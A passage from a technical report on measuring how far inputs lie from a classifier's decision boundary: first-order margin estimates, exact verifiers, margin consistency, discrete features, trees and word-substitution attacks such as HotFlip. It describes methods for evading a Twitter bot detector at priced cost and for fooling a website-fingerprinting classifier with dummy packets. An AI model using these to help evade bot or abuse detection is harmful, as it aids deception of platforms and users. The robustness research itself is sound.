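The comparison of attack distances with proved minima by Carlini and colleagues, described earlier, also covered an adversarially trained version of their small MNIST network. These are the results for the searches that the verifier finished:

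| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Average proved minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | infinity-norm | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | infinity-norm | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | 1-norm | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps of individual searches, so it can't be calculated from the two averages beside it. For the ordinary network in the 1-norm, the verifier finished only six searches, too few for a useful average.

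The attack was more accurate for comparing the two networks than for measuring individual distances. The verifier finished 35 infinity-norm searches on both networks. For these, adversarial training raised the proved minimum by a factor of 4.2 and the attack's distance by a factor of 4.3. The attack overshot by a similar proportion on both networks, so most of the error cancelled in the comparison.

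The errors tended to cluster by image, however. If the attack overshot for one target digit, it often overshot for others from the same image. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum distance was 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's result. An error this large can move an image far up a ranking even if the average error is small. Starting the attack from random points didn't help much, but a small first step towards the true nearest point led the attack to it.

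Using several attacks makes the reference more accurate. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared the results with exact distances. The pool of attacks overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The error was also predictable, because the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances.

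*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* made a similar comparison at a fixed perturbation size. For one robustly trained MNIST network, projected gradient descent gave an error rate of 2.62% for perturbations of up to 0.1 in the infinity-norm. An exact search showed the rate was at least 2.73%, so the attack missed about 11 images in 10,000.

All these networks are small enough for exact methods. On larger networks attacks may overshoot by more, and nobody can measure by how much.

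### The ratio compared with the nearest boundary point

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested the first-order estimate itself. They trained a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its input was 200 wavelet coefficients, which describe the image's patterns at different scales, instead of the pixels. The activation was the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, so the network had no linear regions. It classified 84% of the test images correctly.

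For each image, they looked for the closest "flip point", the nearest input at which the two classes tie, and measured its distance from the image in the 2-norm. They used several optimisation programs, which almost always found the same point. In fewer than 5% of cases, one type of program found a closer point than the others. This agreement is good evidence that the flip points were the nearest ones, but doesn't prove it.

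The estimate was about half the true distance for images less than 0.01 from the boundary. For images farther away, it was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more.

A search along the same gradient did much better. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the line of steepest descent from each image until it crossed the boundary. On average, the distance to the crossing was 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, though, the line left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary.

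The two results together show where the error came from. If r is the first-order estimate, t the distance to the boundary along the initial gradient and d the minimal distance, then

$$\frac{r}{d}=\frac{r}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{d}.$$

The fraction r/t measures how well the initial slope predicts the crossing on that line. The fraction t/d measures how much longer the line is than the shortest route, so it is never below 1. In this network the line was only 6% longer on average, and almost all the error came from the slope. If the estimate is a twentieth of the distance along the line, the margin falls about twenty times faster at the image than its average rate along the line to the boundary.

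Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also warn that the gradient's direction is unreliable, because the angle between it and the direction of the closest flip point tended to grow with distance. However, a moderate angle adds little distance. If the boundary is flat, a direction that is 19 degrees off makes the path to it only 6% longer.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary don't state whether they linearised the logits or the softmax probabilities. They took the formula from Elsayed and colleagues, and *Does simple trump complex?* describes that formula as using derivatives of the logits. But Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed their network's output with softmax.

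The error would be in the same direction whether the reported estimate used logits or probabilities. Linearising probabilities makes the estimate larger, as in the earlier logistic example, so if the reported estimate used probabilities, the estimate from logits would have been even smaller.

The factor of two near the boundary is odd, because in a smooth network the estimate should become exact as the distance shrinks to zero. This network's gradient may change a lot even within 0.01, or the calculation may include a constant factor. For example, subtracting 0.5 from one class's probability but dividing by the gradient of the difference between both probabilities would halve every estimate. The paper doesn't discuss this, and a constant factor of two could not explain errors of a factor of 20.

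The experiment covers one unusual network with two classes, so its numbers may not carry over to other networks. It shows that the estimate can be far too small in practice. Flat spots and saturated activations cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too large, which is more dangerous for anyone who wants to know whether a decision is robust.

### Searching along the gradient on four datasets

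Brau and colleagues measured the distance along the initial gradient on networks closer to common practice: small convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and German traffic signs, and a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They located the boundary along each rival's gradient by repeatedly halving an interval, and kept the shortest distance.

Brau and colleagues measured the result of this search (t above) and did not report the plain ratio of margin to gradient norm (r above).

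Their reference was a penalty attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's, which took up to 10,000 gradient steps for each penalty weight and adjusted the weight 12 times. The table gives average distances in the 2-norm, followed by the distance from the boundary within which their factor-of-two bound held:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference attack | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 2.62 |
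| DeepFool | 1.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| Search along the initial gradient | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 3.67 |
| Factor-of-two bound held up to | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

Some of these networks take normalised pixels, so distances in different columns are not comparable. The search's average distance was 1.2 times the reference on MNIST, 1.4 times on traffic signs, 1.8 times on Fashion-MNIST and 2.2 times on CIFAR-10. The reference is an upper bound, so the search overestimated the true average minimum distance by at least these factors.

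Even an estimate that predicted the crossing on each line perfectly would therefore have been too large by more than a factor of two on average on CIFAR-10. The direction caused a much larger error here than in the ships-and-planes network, where it caused an error of 6%. That network had 200 inputs and one rival class, while the CIFAR-10 network had 3,072 inputs and nine rival classes, but the experiments don't show which difference mattered.

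DeepFool was closer to the reference on three of the four datasets, and the single-gradient search was slightly closer on MNIST. Brau and colleagues also grouped the images by reference distance. The search was accurate for images near the boundary, and DeepFool was more accurate than the search for those farther away.

On traffic signs, which have 43 classes, checking each rival class separately gave an average distance of 3.67. The faster version of the search, which follows only the smallest margin, gave an average of 4.89, a third more.

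The last row of the table gives a measured value for the unknown distance in the theorem of Brau and colleagues. They took a random 60% of the test images, found those for which the search gave a distance more than twice the reference distance, and recorded the smallest reference distance among them. That value was about half the average reference distance on MNIST and about a third of it on the other datasets.

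A single bad image determines this value, so testing more images can only lower it. A stronger reference attack can also lower it. Brau and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they tested a tighter bound, with a factor of 1.46. If the bound holds for an image, no attack can succeed within the search distance divided by 1.46. But on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded within that distance for at least one image that was supposedly close enough to the boundary for the bound to hold.

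Averages can hide such failures. When Brau and colleagues replaced interval halving with Newton's method on CIFAR-10, the average distance fell only from 1.09 to 1.08, but the distance within which the factor-of-two bound held fell from 0.17 to 0.01. They suggest that Newton's method sometimes converges to a later crossing on the line instead of the first.

### Ranking by the logit margin alone

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit margin, without any gradient, ranks a model's inputs by their distance to the boundary. They call a model margin-consistent if the two rankings agree. For any given distance, a perfectly margin-consistent model has a threshold on the logit margin that separates the inputs an attacker can flip within that distance from those the attacker can't. They also prove that if the rankings disagree, there is at least one distance for which no such threshold exists.

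The tests covered 32 networks trained for robustness, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. The reference distances, measured in the infinity norm for all 10,000 test images, came from the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack with no limit on perturbation size. As a check, each model's robust accuracy at 8/255 was calculated from these distances and compared with AutoAttack's result. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

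The Kendall rank correlation measures agreement between the two rankings. It is the share of image pairs that they put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.74, for example, means that the logit margin orders about 87% of the pairs correctly.

For 30 of the 32 models, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.86. Ngnawé and colleagues then used the logit margin to detect vulnerable images, meaning those whose predicted class the attack could change within 8/255. The table gives two measures of how well this worked. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The second is the false alarm rate, the share of robust images that the detector flags when its threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

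| Model and score | Kendall correlation | Vulnerable image ranks lower | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 models, logit margin | 0.68 to 0.86 | 93% to 98% | 12% to 33% |
| Ding and colleagues' model, logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| The same model, learned score | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues' model, logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| The same model, learned score | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

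The logit margin was almost useless as a detector for the two exceptions. For these, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with attack-measured distances. The network takes the features before the last layer and predicts the distance. Its predictions worked much better, so the features contained information about the distance that was missing from the logit margin.

Both exceptions came from training methods that try to increase each image's distance from the boundary, which may have changed how the margin relates to that distance. But a 2-norm model from Ding and colleagues had a correlation of 0.66, so the training method doesn't always have this effect. Robust accuracy doesn't explain the exceptions, since Xu and colleagues' model scored 64%, one of the highest in the comparison.

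### Whether the gradient norm improves the ranking

Ngnawé and colleagues divided the margin by the norm of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights, which gives the exact distance to the decision boundary in feature space. This barely changed the correlation, which rose by at most 0.04 across 26 models and changed by no more than 0.01 on CIFAR-100. They did not test the first-order estimate, so their results don't show whether dividing by the input gradient's norm improves the ranking.

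The input gradient also reflects the earlier layers, so it could correct errors that the weights can't. Suppose one image has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 10, and another has a margin of 1 and a norm of 2. The logit margin ranks the first image as more robust, but dividing by the norm gives estimated distances of 0.2 and 0.5, which reverses the order. The new order is correct if the gradients stay the same up to the boundary, but it can be wrong if the second image merely lies in a flat spot.

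The strong correlations suggest that dividing the margin by the gradient norm would change the ranking little in most of these models. Ngnawé and colleagues propose that the layers before the last one stretch distances towards the boundary by about the same factor for every image. The margin would then fall at a similar rate for every image, and dividing by that rate would leave the order unchanged. In support, they found that an image's distance to its nearest adversarial example in input space correlated with the distance between the two in feature space, which correlated with the logit margin.

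*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from 84 runs of convolutional networks and transformers. It measured how far each image's logits moved under perturbations, which is related to the size of the gradient. Among images with similar margins, this movement barely distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones. Adding both the movement and a measure of prediction consistency to the margin improved the separation of correct from incorrect predictions by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images whose predicted class changed had small margins.

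That experiment tested predictions of mistakes on unperturbed images, but a classifier can be right about an image even if a small perturbation would change its decision. A direct test would rank the same images by logit margin and by the first-order estimate, then compare each ranking with the ranking by distances from a strong attack. It should include models like the two exceptions, where the logit margin leaves the most room for improvement.

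### Why a good ranking can have the wrong distances

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, and so does squaring the scores if they are all positive. Even a perfect rank correlation therefore doesn't show what distance a given score corresponds to.

Detection thresholds can differ widely between models even when both have strong correlations. To catch 95% of the images that an attack could flip within 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues needed a logit-margin threshold of 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 model and 11.04 for another, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.75 respectively. An image with a logit margin of 3 would pass as robust in the first model, but the detector would flag it in the second.

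Part of this difference may come from the scale of the logits, which cancels in the first-order estimate. The estimate is therefore a better starting point than the logit margin for comparing models. But if it is twice the true distance for one model and half the true distance for another, it ranks each model's images correctly while making equal distances look four times as large in the first model.

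Attacking a sample of the images can calibrate the logit margin for a given model. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images, chose the margin threshold that best reproduced the robust accuracy on this sample, and applied it to all 10,000 images. The estimates of robust accuracy were close to published values for the margin-consistent models, but not for the two exceptions. For some models, a sample of 100 was enough.

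The same procedure could calibrate the first-order estimate if the new inputs resemble the sample. A ranking that is good overall may be poor for particular classes. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation was strong in every class for a margin-consistent model, but varied a lot between classes for a weakly consistent one.

The choice of attack seems to affect the ranking of images less than one might expect. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) compared the perturbation sizes that different attacks needed for each image, and reports that the ranking from a single-step gradient attack agreed almost as well with rankings from very different attacks as with the ranking from a similar one. A weak attack can overestimate the smallest perturbation for every image and still rank the images in roughly the right order.

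### ImageNet and transformers

Ngnawé and colleagues also tested five robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images each, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The four convolutional networks had correlations between 0.73 and 0.78, similar to those on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer had the lowest correlation, 0.63, and the highest false alarm rate, 36%. Three transformers trained on the smaller CIFAR images had correlations of 0.71, 0.75 and 0.81, so the low value on ImageNet may be specific to that model or its training. Ten CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness in the 2-norm had correlations from 0.66 to 0.80.

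Reference distances may be less accurate for some transformers. An attack that stops at the boundary should leave almost no logit margin. For most of the CIFAR models, the 99th percentile of the logit margin at the attack's end points was below 0.2. For the largest of the three CIFAR transformers, it was 1.64, more than half of the model's detection threshold of 3.01, so the attack seems to have ended well beyond the boundary for at least one image in a hundred. One convolutional network had a similar problem, with a 99th percentile of 1.32.

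Later work has extended margin consistency without repeating this comparison. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to microscope slides of lung tumours, using vision transformers and residual networks. The paper reports Kendall correlations between the logit margin and the distance in feature space of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data. These two quantities are closely related, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that either one follows the distance in input space.

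Scionis and colleagues developed their attack ensembles for ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10, so the ensembles could supply better reference distances for large models. The first-order estimate would take fewer passes than the ensembles on the same ImageNet images.

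## Discrete inputs: feature changes and word substitutions

The first-order estimate assumes that an input can move by any amount in any direction, but many inputs can change only in steps. A spam filter may record only whether each word occurs in a message, and a text classifier takes in whole words or characters. For these inputs, the useful distance is usually the number of changes needed to flip the decision, or their total weight if some changes count more than others.

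### Counting changes in a linear model

Suppose a linear detector has binary features and a margin of 1.05. Changing one particular feature would lower the margin by 0.4, and changing any one of many others would lower it by 0.1. Each change adds 1 to the perturbation's 1-norm, so the estimate is the margin divided by the largest weight, 1.05/0.4, or about 2.6. This suggests that three changes are enough to flip the detector's decision, but it takes eight, because only one lowers the margin by 0.4 and the other seven lower it by 0.1 each.

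The estimate is too small because it moves the most effective feature by 2.6 units, and a binary feature can move by at most 1. If we keep every feature between 0 and 1, as we did for pixels, the distance rises to 1 + 0.65/0.1 = 7.5. Rounding up gives 8, the correct answer, so most of the error came from ignoring the limits and only a little from allowing fractional changes.

If the features of a linear model can change independently and at equal cost, we can find the exact minimum number of changes by sorting the possible drops in the margin and adding them up, largest first, until they exceed the margin. With unequal costs, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Choosing the best-value changes first doesn't always work. For example, a change that lowers the margin by 0.9 for 80 cents is better value than one that lowers it by 1 for a dollar, but if the margin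 is 0.95, only the second is enough by itself.

In a nonlinear model, the gradient may be almost unrelated to the effect of changing a binary feature. The margins 1 − 2a and 1 − 2a² are equal when a is 0 or 1, so they describe the same classifier if a is binary. At a = 0, however, the first has a slope of −2 and the second has a slope of 0. The estimate is therefore 0.5 for the first and undefined for the second, although changing a to 1 flips the decision in both cases. The training data contain no values between 0 and 1, so they don't determine the slope there.

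With a few hundred features, we can run the model once for each possible change and record the actual drop in the margin instead of estimating it from the gradient. These drops are exact for single changes, but the drop from changing several features together may differ from the sum of their individual drops.

### Searching for the cheapest changes

Kulynych and colleagues represent the possible changes as a graph. Each node is a version of the input, and each edge is a permitted change with a cost. The A* algorithm keeps a list of the versions it has reached and repeatedly takes the one with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If that version flips the decision, the search ends. Otherwise, A* adds the versions one change away to the list. The estimated remaining cost is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient.

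Their main test used a logistic regression that detects Twitter bots with 88% accuracy. They divided each numerical feature, such as the number of replies, into 20 ranges. Each change either moved one feature to the next range up or down, or added or removed an app that the account used for posting. The model had a separate binary input for each range, so moving to the next range switched one input off and another on, a distance of 2 in the 1-norm.

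For the 41 test accounts that the model classified as bots, the smallest perturbation that flipped the classification took 2.2 changes on average. Making the model at least 75% confident that the account was human took 3.9 changes on average. The size of the discrete perturbation was up to 26 times the continuous 1-norm distance for flipping the classification, and up to 486 times for reaching 75% confidence. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that the continuous distance greatly understates what an attacker has to do.

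The largest ratio is a poor guide to a typical account, though. An account almost on the decision boundary has a continuous distance near zero, but the discrete cost of changing its classification is still at least 2. At that cost, a ratio of 26 corresponds to a continuous distance of 0.08. Across the paper's dataset, the average continuous distance was 2.18 and the average discrete cost was 4.4, so the typical ratio was probably closer to two.

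The figure of 486 is harder to explain. Every account started with less than 50% confidence that it was human, so its score had to rise by at least ln 3, or 1.1, to reach 75%, and the continuous distance can't be close to zero. The reported mean of 3.9 changes and standard deviation of 2.7 also imply that none of the 41 accounts needed more than about 21 changes, or a distance of 42. A ratio of 486 would then require a weight of about 13 on a single input, but the changes in the paper's examples raised the score by only about 1 each. Perhaps the two distances were computed for different thresholds.

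As a guide for the search, the continuous distance worked well. A* examined up to 32 times fewer versions than a search without an estimate. The norm made a big difference, as the averages show:

| Norm | Average estimate | Cost of one change |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 2.18 | 2 |
| 2-norm | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| infinity-norm | 0.059 | 1 |

With the 2-norm or the infinity-norm, the search took as long as it did without an estimate. An account that the model still classifies as a bot needs at least one more change, so an estimate smaller than a single change adds almost no information.

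Multiplying the estimate by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster. In theory, the result could have up to five times the minimum cost, but every simple flip the faster search found still had that minimum. A simpler search that kept only the most promising version at each step also found the minimum-cost simple flips, but without any guarantee.

The graph can also represent costs in money. At the time, online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. Kulynych and colleagues allowed only changes that an attacker could buy from such services. An attacker could then flip the decision for 70% of the accounts, at an average minimum cost of $35.70, but a high-confidence flip was possible for only 19%. For the remaining 30%, no permitted change flips the decision, so the discrete distance is infinite even though the continuous distance is finite.

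### When the continuous distance is a valid lower bound

The exact continuous distance never exceeds the discrete cost if two conditions hold. First, the continuous problem must include every input that the discrete problem permits. Second, each change must cost at least as much as the norm of the difference it makes. If the cheapest series of changes leads from x through x₁, x₂ and so on to x*, where the decision flips, then

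$$d(x)\le\|x^*-x\|\le\|x_1-x\|+\|x_2-x_1\|+\dots+\|x^*-x_{n-1}\|\le\text{total cost}.$$

The first step holds because x* is one of the inputs allowed in the continuous problem, and the second because the direct distance between two points is never greater than the length of a route between them. The bound can be loose if the route is long. In the bot detector, moving a feature up by three ranges takes a route of length 6, but the start and end points differ in only two binary inputs, so the direct distance is 2.

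The second condition failed in another application by Kulynych and colleagues. They inserted dummy packets into web traffic so that an eavesdropper's classifier could not recognise which sites a person was visiting. The classifier's features were interpolated running totals of packets, so the number of inserted packets had no simple relation to any norm of the features. They used the classifier's score as a guide instead. This fooled the classifier on all 577 traffic recordings they tried. The recordings averaged 1,750 packets, and the attack added an average of 12 dummy packets to each. The numbers of added packets are only upper bounds on the minimum needed.

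Linearising a nonlinear model removes the guarantee, because the first-order estimate can exceed the continuous distance. Suppose the margin is

$$m(a,b)=1-0.1a-0.1b-2ab$$

and both features are binary and start at 0. The gradient gives a 1-norm estimate of 10. But changing both features lowers the margin to −1.2, so two changes are enough. An A* search with this estimate could put off exploring this route and return a flip that takes five changes elsewhere.

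Kulynych and colleagues tried the first-order estimate on a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a nonlinear classifier whose score depends on how similar the input is to certain training examples. They also ran a search without the estimate to find the true minimum costs. For every account, A* with the estimate found a minimum-cost change that flipped the classifier's decision, and it examined far fewer versions of the account than the other search. But calculating the gradients took so long that A* saved no time unless they multiplied the estimate by more than 2.

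A* can find the minimum-cost flip even if some estimates are too large, so this result doesn't show that the estimate was always a lower bound. If the estimate is known never to be more than c times the remaining cost, the flip that A* finds has at most c times the minimum cost. Using a certificate as the estimate restores the guarantee that A* finds the minimum-cost flip, but a certificate usually takes more computation and may be too small to guide the search.

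### Rounding pixels

Pixels in an 8-bit image also change in steps, and for ordinary networks these steps can be larger than the perturbation's change to each value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and SuperDeepFool found perturbations with a 2-norm of about 0.09 for ordinary ImageNet networks. If such a perturbation is spread evenly, each value changes by 0.00023, or 6% of a step, so saving the image in 8 bits rounds every value back to its original and removes the perturbation.

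An attacker can instead move some of the values by a full step and leave the others alone. If the margin is linear and all its rates have the same size, this takes about 8,900 changes. The effect on the distance depends on the norm:

| Norm | Smallest distance with any pixel values | Smallest distance with whole steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| 2-norm | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| infinity-norm | 0.00023 | 0.0039 |

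The 1-norm distance stays the same, the 2-norm distance is four times larger and the infinity-norm distance is 17 times larger. Real gradients are uneven, so an attacker would change the pixels with the largest rates, and the 2-norm distance would grow by less. The steps matter much less for a network that withstands changes of about 8/255. If the margin is linear, the attacker can round every change up to the next step, which adds less than 1/255 to the infinity-norm distance.

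The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation for 8-bit images only if the adversarial image still changes the classifier's decision after rounding to 8-bit values. Running the network on the rounded image is enough to check this.

We can also use a grid of discrete inputs to approximate the continuous distance. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) proves that checking a finite grid of inputs is enough if the network has a known Lipschitz constant and the grid is fine enough. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change between neighbouring points, and the error in the distance is at most about the grid spacing. An A* search of the grid gives lower bounds and a randomised tree search gives upper bounds, and both improve as the search continues.

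An 8-bit grid is too coarse for this purpose when images are large. In the 2-norm, the centre of a grid cell is 0.055 from the nearest 8-bit image for MNIST, but 0.76 for the colour image above. The second distance is more than eight times the size of the perturbation. The proof by Wu and colleagues also doesn't cover distances that count the number of changed pixels.

### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which contains the score. Random forests and boosted trees combine the scores of many trees. The combined score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the first-order estimate is undefined.

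For example, take two trees with one threshold each:

$$m(a,b)=1-0.6\,[a>0.3]-0.7\,[b>0.5],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0), the margin is 1 and its gradient is zero. Crossing one threshold isn't enough, but crossing both lowers the margin to −0.3. The minimal distance is therefore 0.5 in the infinity-norm, 0.58 in the 2-norm and 0.8 in the 1-norm.

If every tree has only one threshold, we can calculate the infinity-norm distance exactly. For a given limit on the perturbation, we find the lowest score that each feature can contribute and add these scores up. The minimal distance is the limit at which the total first reaches zero. This method fails for deeper trees, where the effect of one feature depends on the others. A single deep tree is still easy, because each leaf covers a box in input space and we can measure the distance to every box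 with a different decision. But the number of possible combinations of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

Mahler (2026), in *Kernel of Partition Paths*, notes that in 2019 Chen and colleagues developed a way to verify boosted trees against changes in the raw input, and Andriushchenko and Hein developed a way to train them with provable robustness. Mahler's own certificate measures distance by the paths that two inputs take through the trees. It certifies a linear model built on these paths, not the original forest. The path distance also doesn't translate into a distance in input space, because a tiny change in the input can cross several thresholds while a large one may cross none.

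A change that fools one model sometimes fools another, which gives an upper bound on the second model's smallest adversarial change, though a smaller one may exist. Kulynych and colleagues tested the smallest changes that fooled their logistic regression on boosted trees trained on the same accounts. Changes that simply flipped the regression's label also fooled the trees in 74% of cases, and changes that flipped it with high confidence did so in 95%.

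### First-order scores for word substitutions

A neural text classifier converts each word or character into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can process. We can calculate the margin's gradient with respect to these numbers, although only certain embeddings correspond to real words. For a word with embedding e_old at position i and a substitute with embedding e_new, the predicted drop in the margin is

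$$s_i=-\nabla_{e_i}m\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}).$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion from the start of the report, with the difference between two embeddings as the perturbation. It needs no dual norm because each substitution fixes the direction and length of the step. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position. Scoring a substitution then takes only a dot product, so it is quick to score all 600,000 single-word substitutions for a 20-word sentence and a 30,000-word vocabulary.

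*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of score for attacks on text classifiers. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the character's place in the alphabet. The score is the gradient's entry for the new character minus its entry for the old one, which equals the formula with embeddings by the chain rule. *HotFlip* applies the score to the training loss, which is enough to choose a substitution, but estimating how many substitutions are necessary requires the margin.

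The count works as it does for binary features. We take the largest predicted drop at each position, sort these drops and add them up until they reach the margin. With several rival classes, we repeat this for each one and take the smallest count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is 3.0 and the three largest predicted drops are 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9. They add up to 3.4, so three substitutions should flip the decision. The actual drops may be quite different:

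| Substitution | Predicted drop | Predicted margin | Actual drop | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Second | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Here the decision stays the same after all three substitutions. With other numbers, the actual drops could be larger than predicted, and one substitution might be enough. The estimated count is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number needed. Running the classifier on the changed text takes one forward pass, and if the decision flips, the count is an upper bound.

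Ebrahimi and colleagues recalculate the gradient after every substitution. Their attack also keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each step, in case the best first change doesn't lead to the best combination. On a character-level classifier of news topics, the attack needed to change 4.18% of the characters on average. For adversarial training, they made all the changes at once after a single backward pass, as the count above assumes. This was faster but produced weaker attacks. After this training, the full attack still succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 98% before.

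### Why the predicted drops are wrong

A word substitution is usually a long step in embedding space. If two embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, the distance between them is 1.41. The possible error grows with the square of this distance, as in the curvature bound. To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only word substitutions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. For embeddings of length 1, this limits the step to at most 0.63, which makes the largest possible error for a given curvature at least five times smaller than for perpendicular embeddings.

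Prediction errors tend to be worse for the substitutions with the largest predicted drops, because a prediction can be large partly by mistake. Suppose the actual drops and the prediction errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same spread. On average, a predicted drop of 1.4 corresponds to an actual drop of 0.7. Testing the predictions on random substitutions would not show how much they overstate the largest drops.

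The effect of one substitution can also depend on the others. In "the film was not good", replacing "not" with "very" makes the review positive, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". Making both changes gives "the film was very bad", which is negative again, so adding the two predicted drops in the margin overestimates their combined effect. In a transformer, a new word can also change how much attention the other words receive. Recalculating the gradient after each substitution accounts for these interactions, but a count of substitutions based on a single gradient ignores them.

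Tokenisation causes another problem. Most modern language models split text into whole words or parts of words, called tokens, so changing one letter may replace a single token with several. The difference between two embeddings can't describe that change. Character-level models avoid this problem but can still react strongly to one letter. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that after "local" became "loral", the nearest word in the model's internal representation was "moral". Inserting a character also shifts the rest of the word, so they score one insertion as a series of replacements.

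A substitution with a large predicted drop may change what the text means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, a classifier should change its decision. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also required the new word to be the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two substitutions changed the classifier's decision on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. An estimate of the number of substitutions needed can be far too low for such rules if it allows every substitution.

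A misleading gradient can also direct the search to the wrong words. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) tested HotFlip on sentiment classifiers with deliberately altered gradients. One substitution flipped the original classifier's decision for 31.7% of the texts. When the gradient emphasised the first word, HotFlip usually changed that word first, and 31.4% of the texts needed two substitutions. The attack recovered because it recalculated the gradient after the wasted substitution. When the gradient emphasised function words such as "the", HotFlip tried to replace all of them before it changed the important words.

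### How well the score finds flips

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) compared a search based on this score with an exhaustive one, using news-topic and film-review classifiers based on BERT, a transformer language model. The exhaustive search tried every word in the vocabulary at every position of about a thousand sentences per dataset. On a graphics processor, this took 197 hours for one dataset and 115 for the other.

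Their faster method first replaces a word with BERT's mask token and runs the classifier. It then uses the gradient at the mask token to predict the effect of each candidate word. This takes a forward and a backward pass for every position, but it came closer to the exhaustive results than using the gradient at the original word. One likely reason is that the forward pass exactly measures the effect of removing the old word, so the linear approximation is needed only to predict the effect of adding the new one.

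Xu and colleagues then test the most promising substitutions on the classifier and stop after a run of failures. They also try words that have flipped many other sentences. The results are the share of sentence-word pairs for which the word can't flip the sentence at any position:

| Dataset | Exhaustive search | Faster search |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews | 83.8% | 86.4% |

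If both columns refer to the same sentences, the faster search found about 93% of the successful pairs for news and 84% for reviews. The search also learned from other sentences, so the gradient doesn't account for all of this success. The comparison also tests only whether the score helps to find flips, so the predicted drops could still be much too large or too small.

We could test the predictions directly by making 100 substitutions one at a time, including those with the largest predicted drops in the margin, and comparing the predicted drops with the actual ones. Repeating this with two or three substitutions at a time would show how much of the error comes from interactions between words. The test is worth running on your own classifier if you want to use the count, since it takes only a few hundred forward passes per sentence.

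For many ordinary classifiers, even a correct count of the substitutions needed to flip the decision may not be very useful. Xu and colleagues could flip the decision on 82.7% of correctly classified news articles and 93.5% of correctly classified film reviews by replacing a single word, while keeping the sentence similar according to an automatic measure. Human raters judged that 87% of the changed news articles and 93% of the changed reviews still deserved their original label. If most inputs have a minimal distance of one substitution, that distance can't show which are more fragile. The share of substitutions that flip the decision is more informative, though it depends on which substitutions are allowed, as HotFlip's much stricter rules show.

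### Certificates for edit distance

A certificate for text needs a limit on how much one edit can change the margin. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derive such a limit for convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one text into another. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents this distance as a suitable basis for Lipschitz constants in language models, because the usual definition assumes real-valued inputs.

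If one edit can change the margin against rival j by at most G_j, then k edits can change it by at most kG_j. The certified number of edits is therefore

$$k(x)=\min_j\left\lfloor\frac{m_j(x)}{G_j}\right\rfloor,$$

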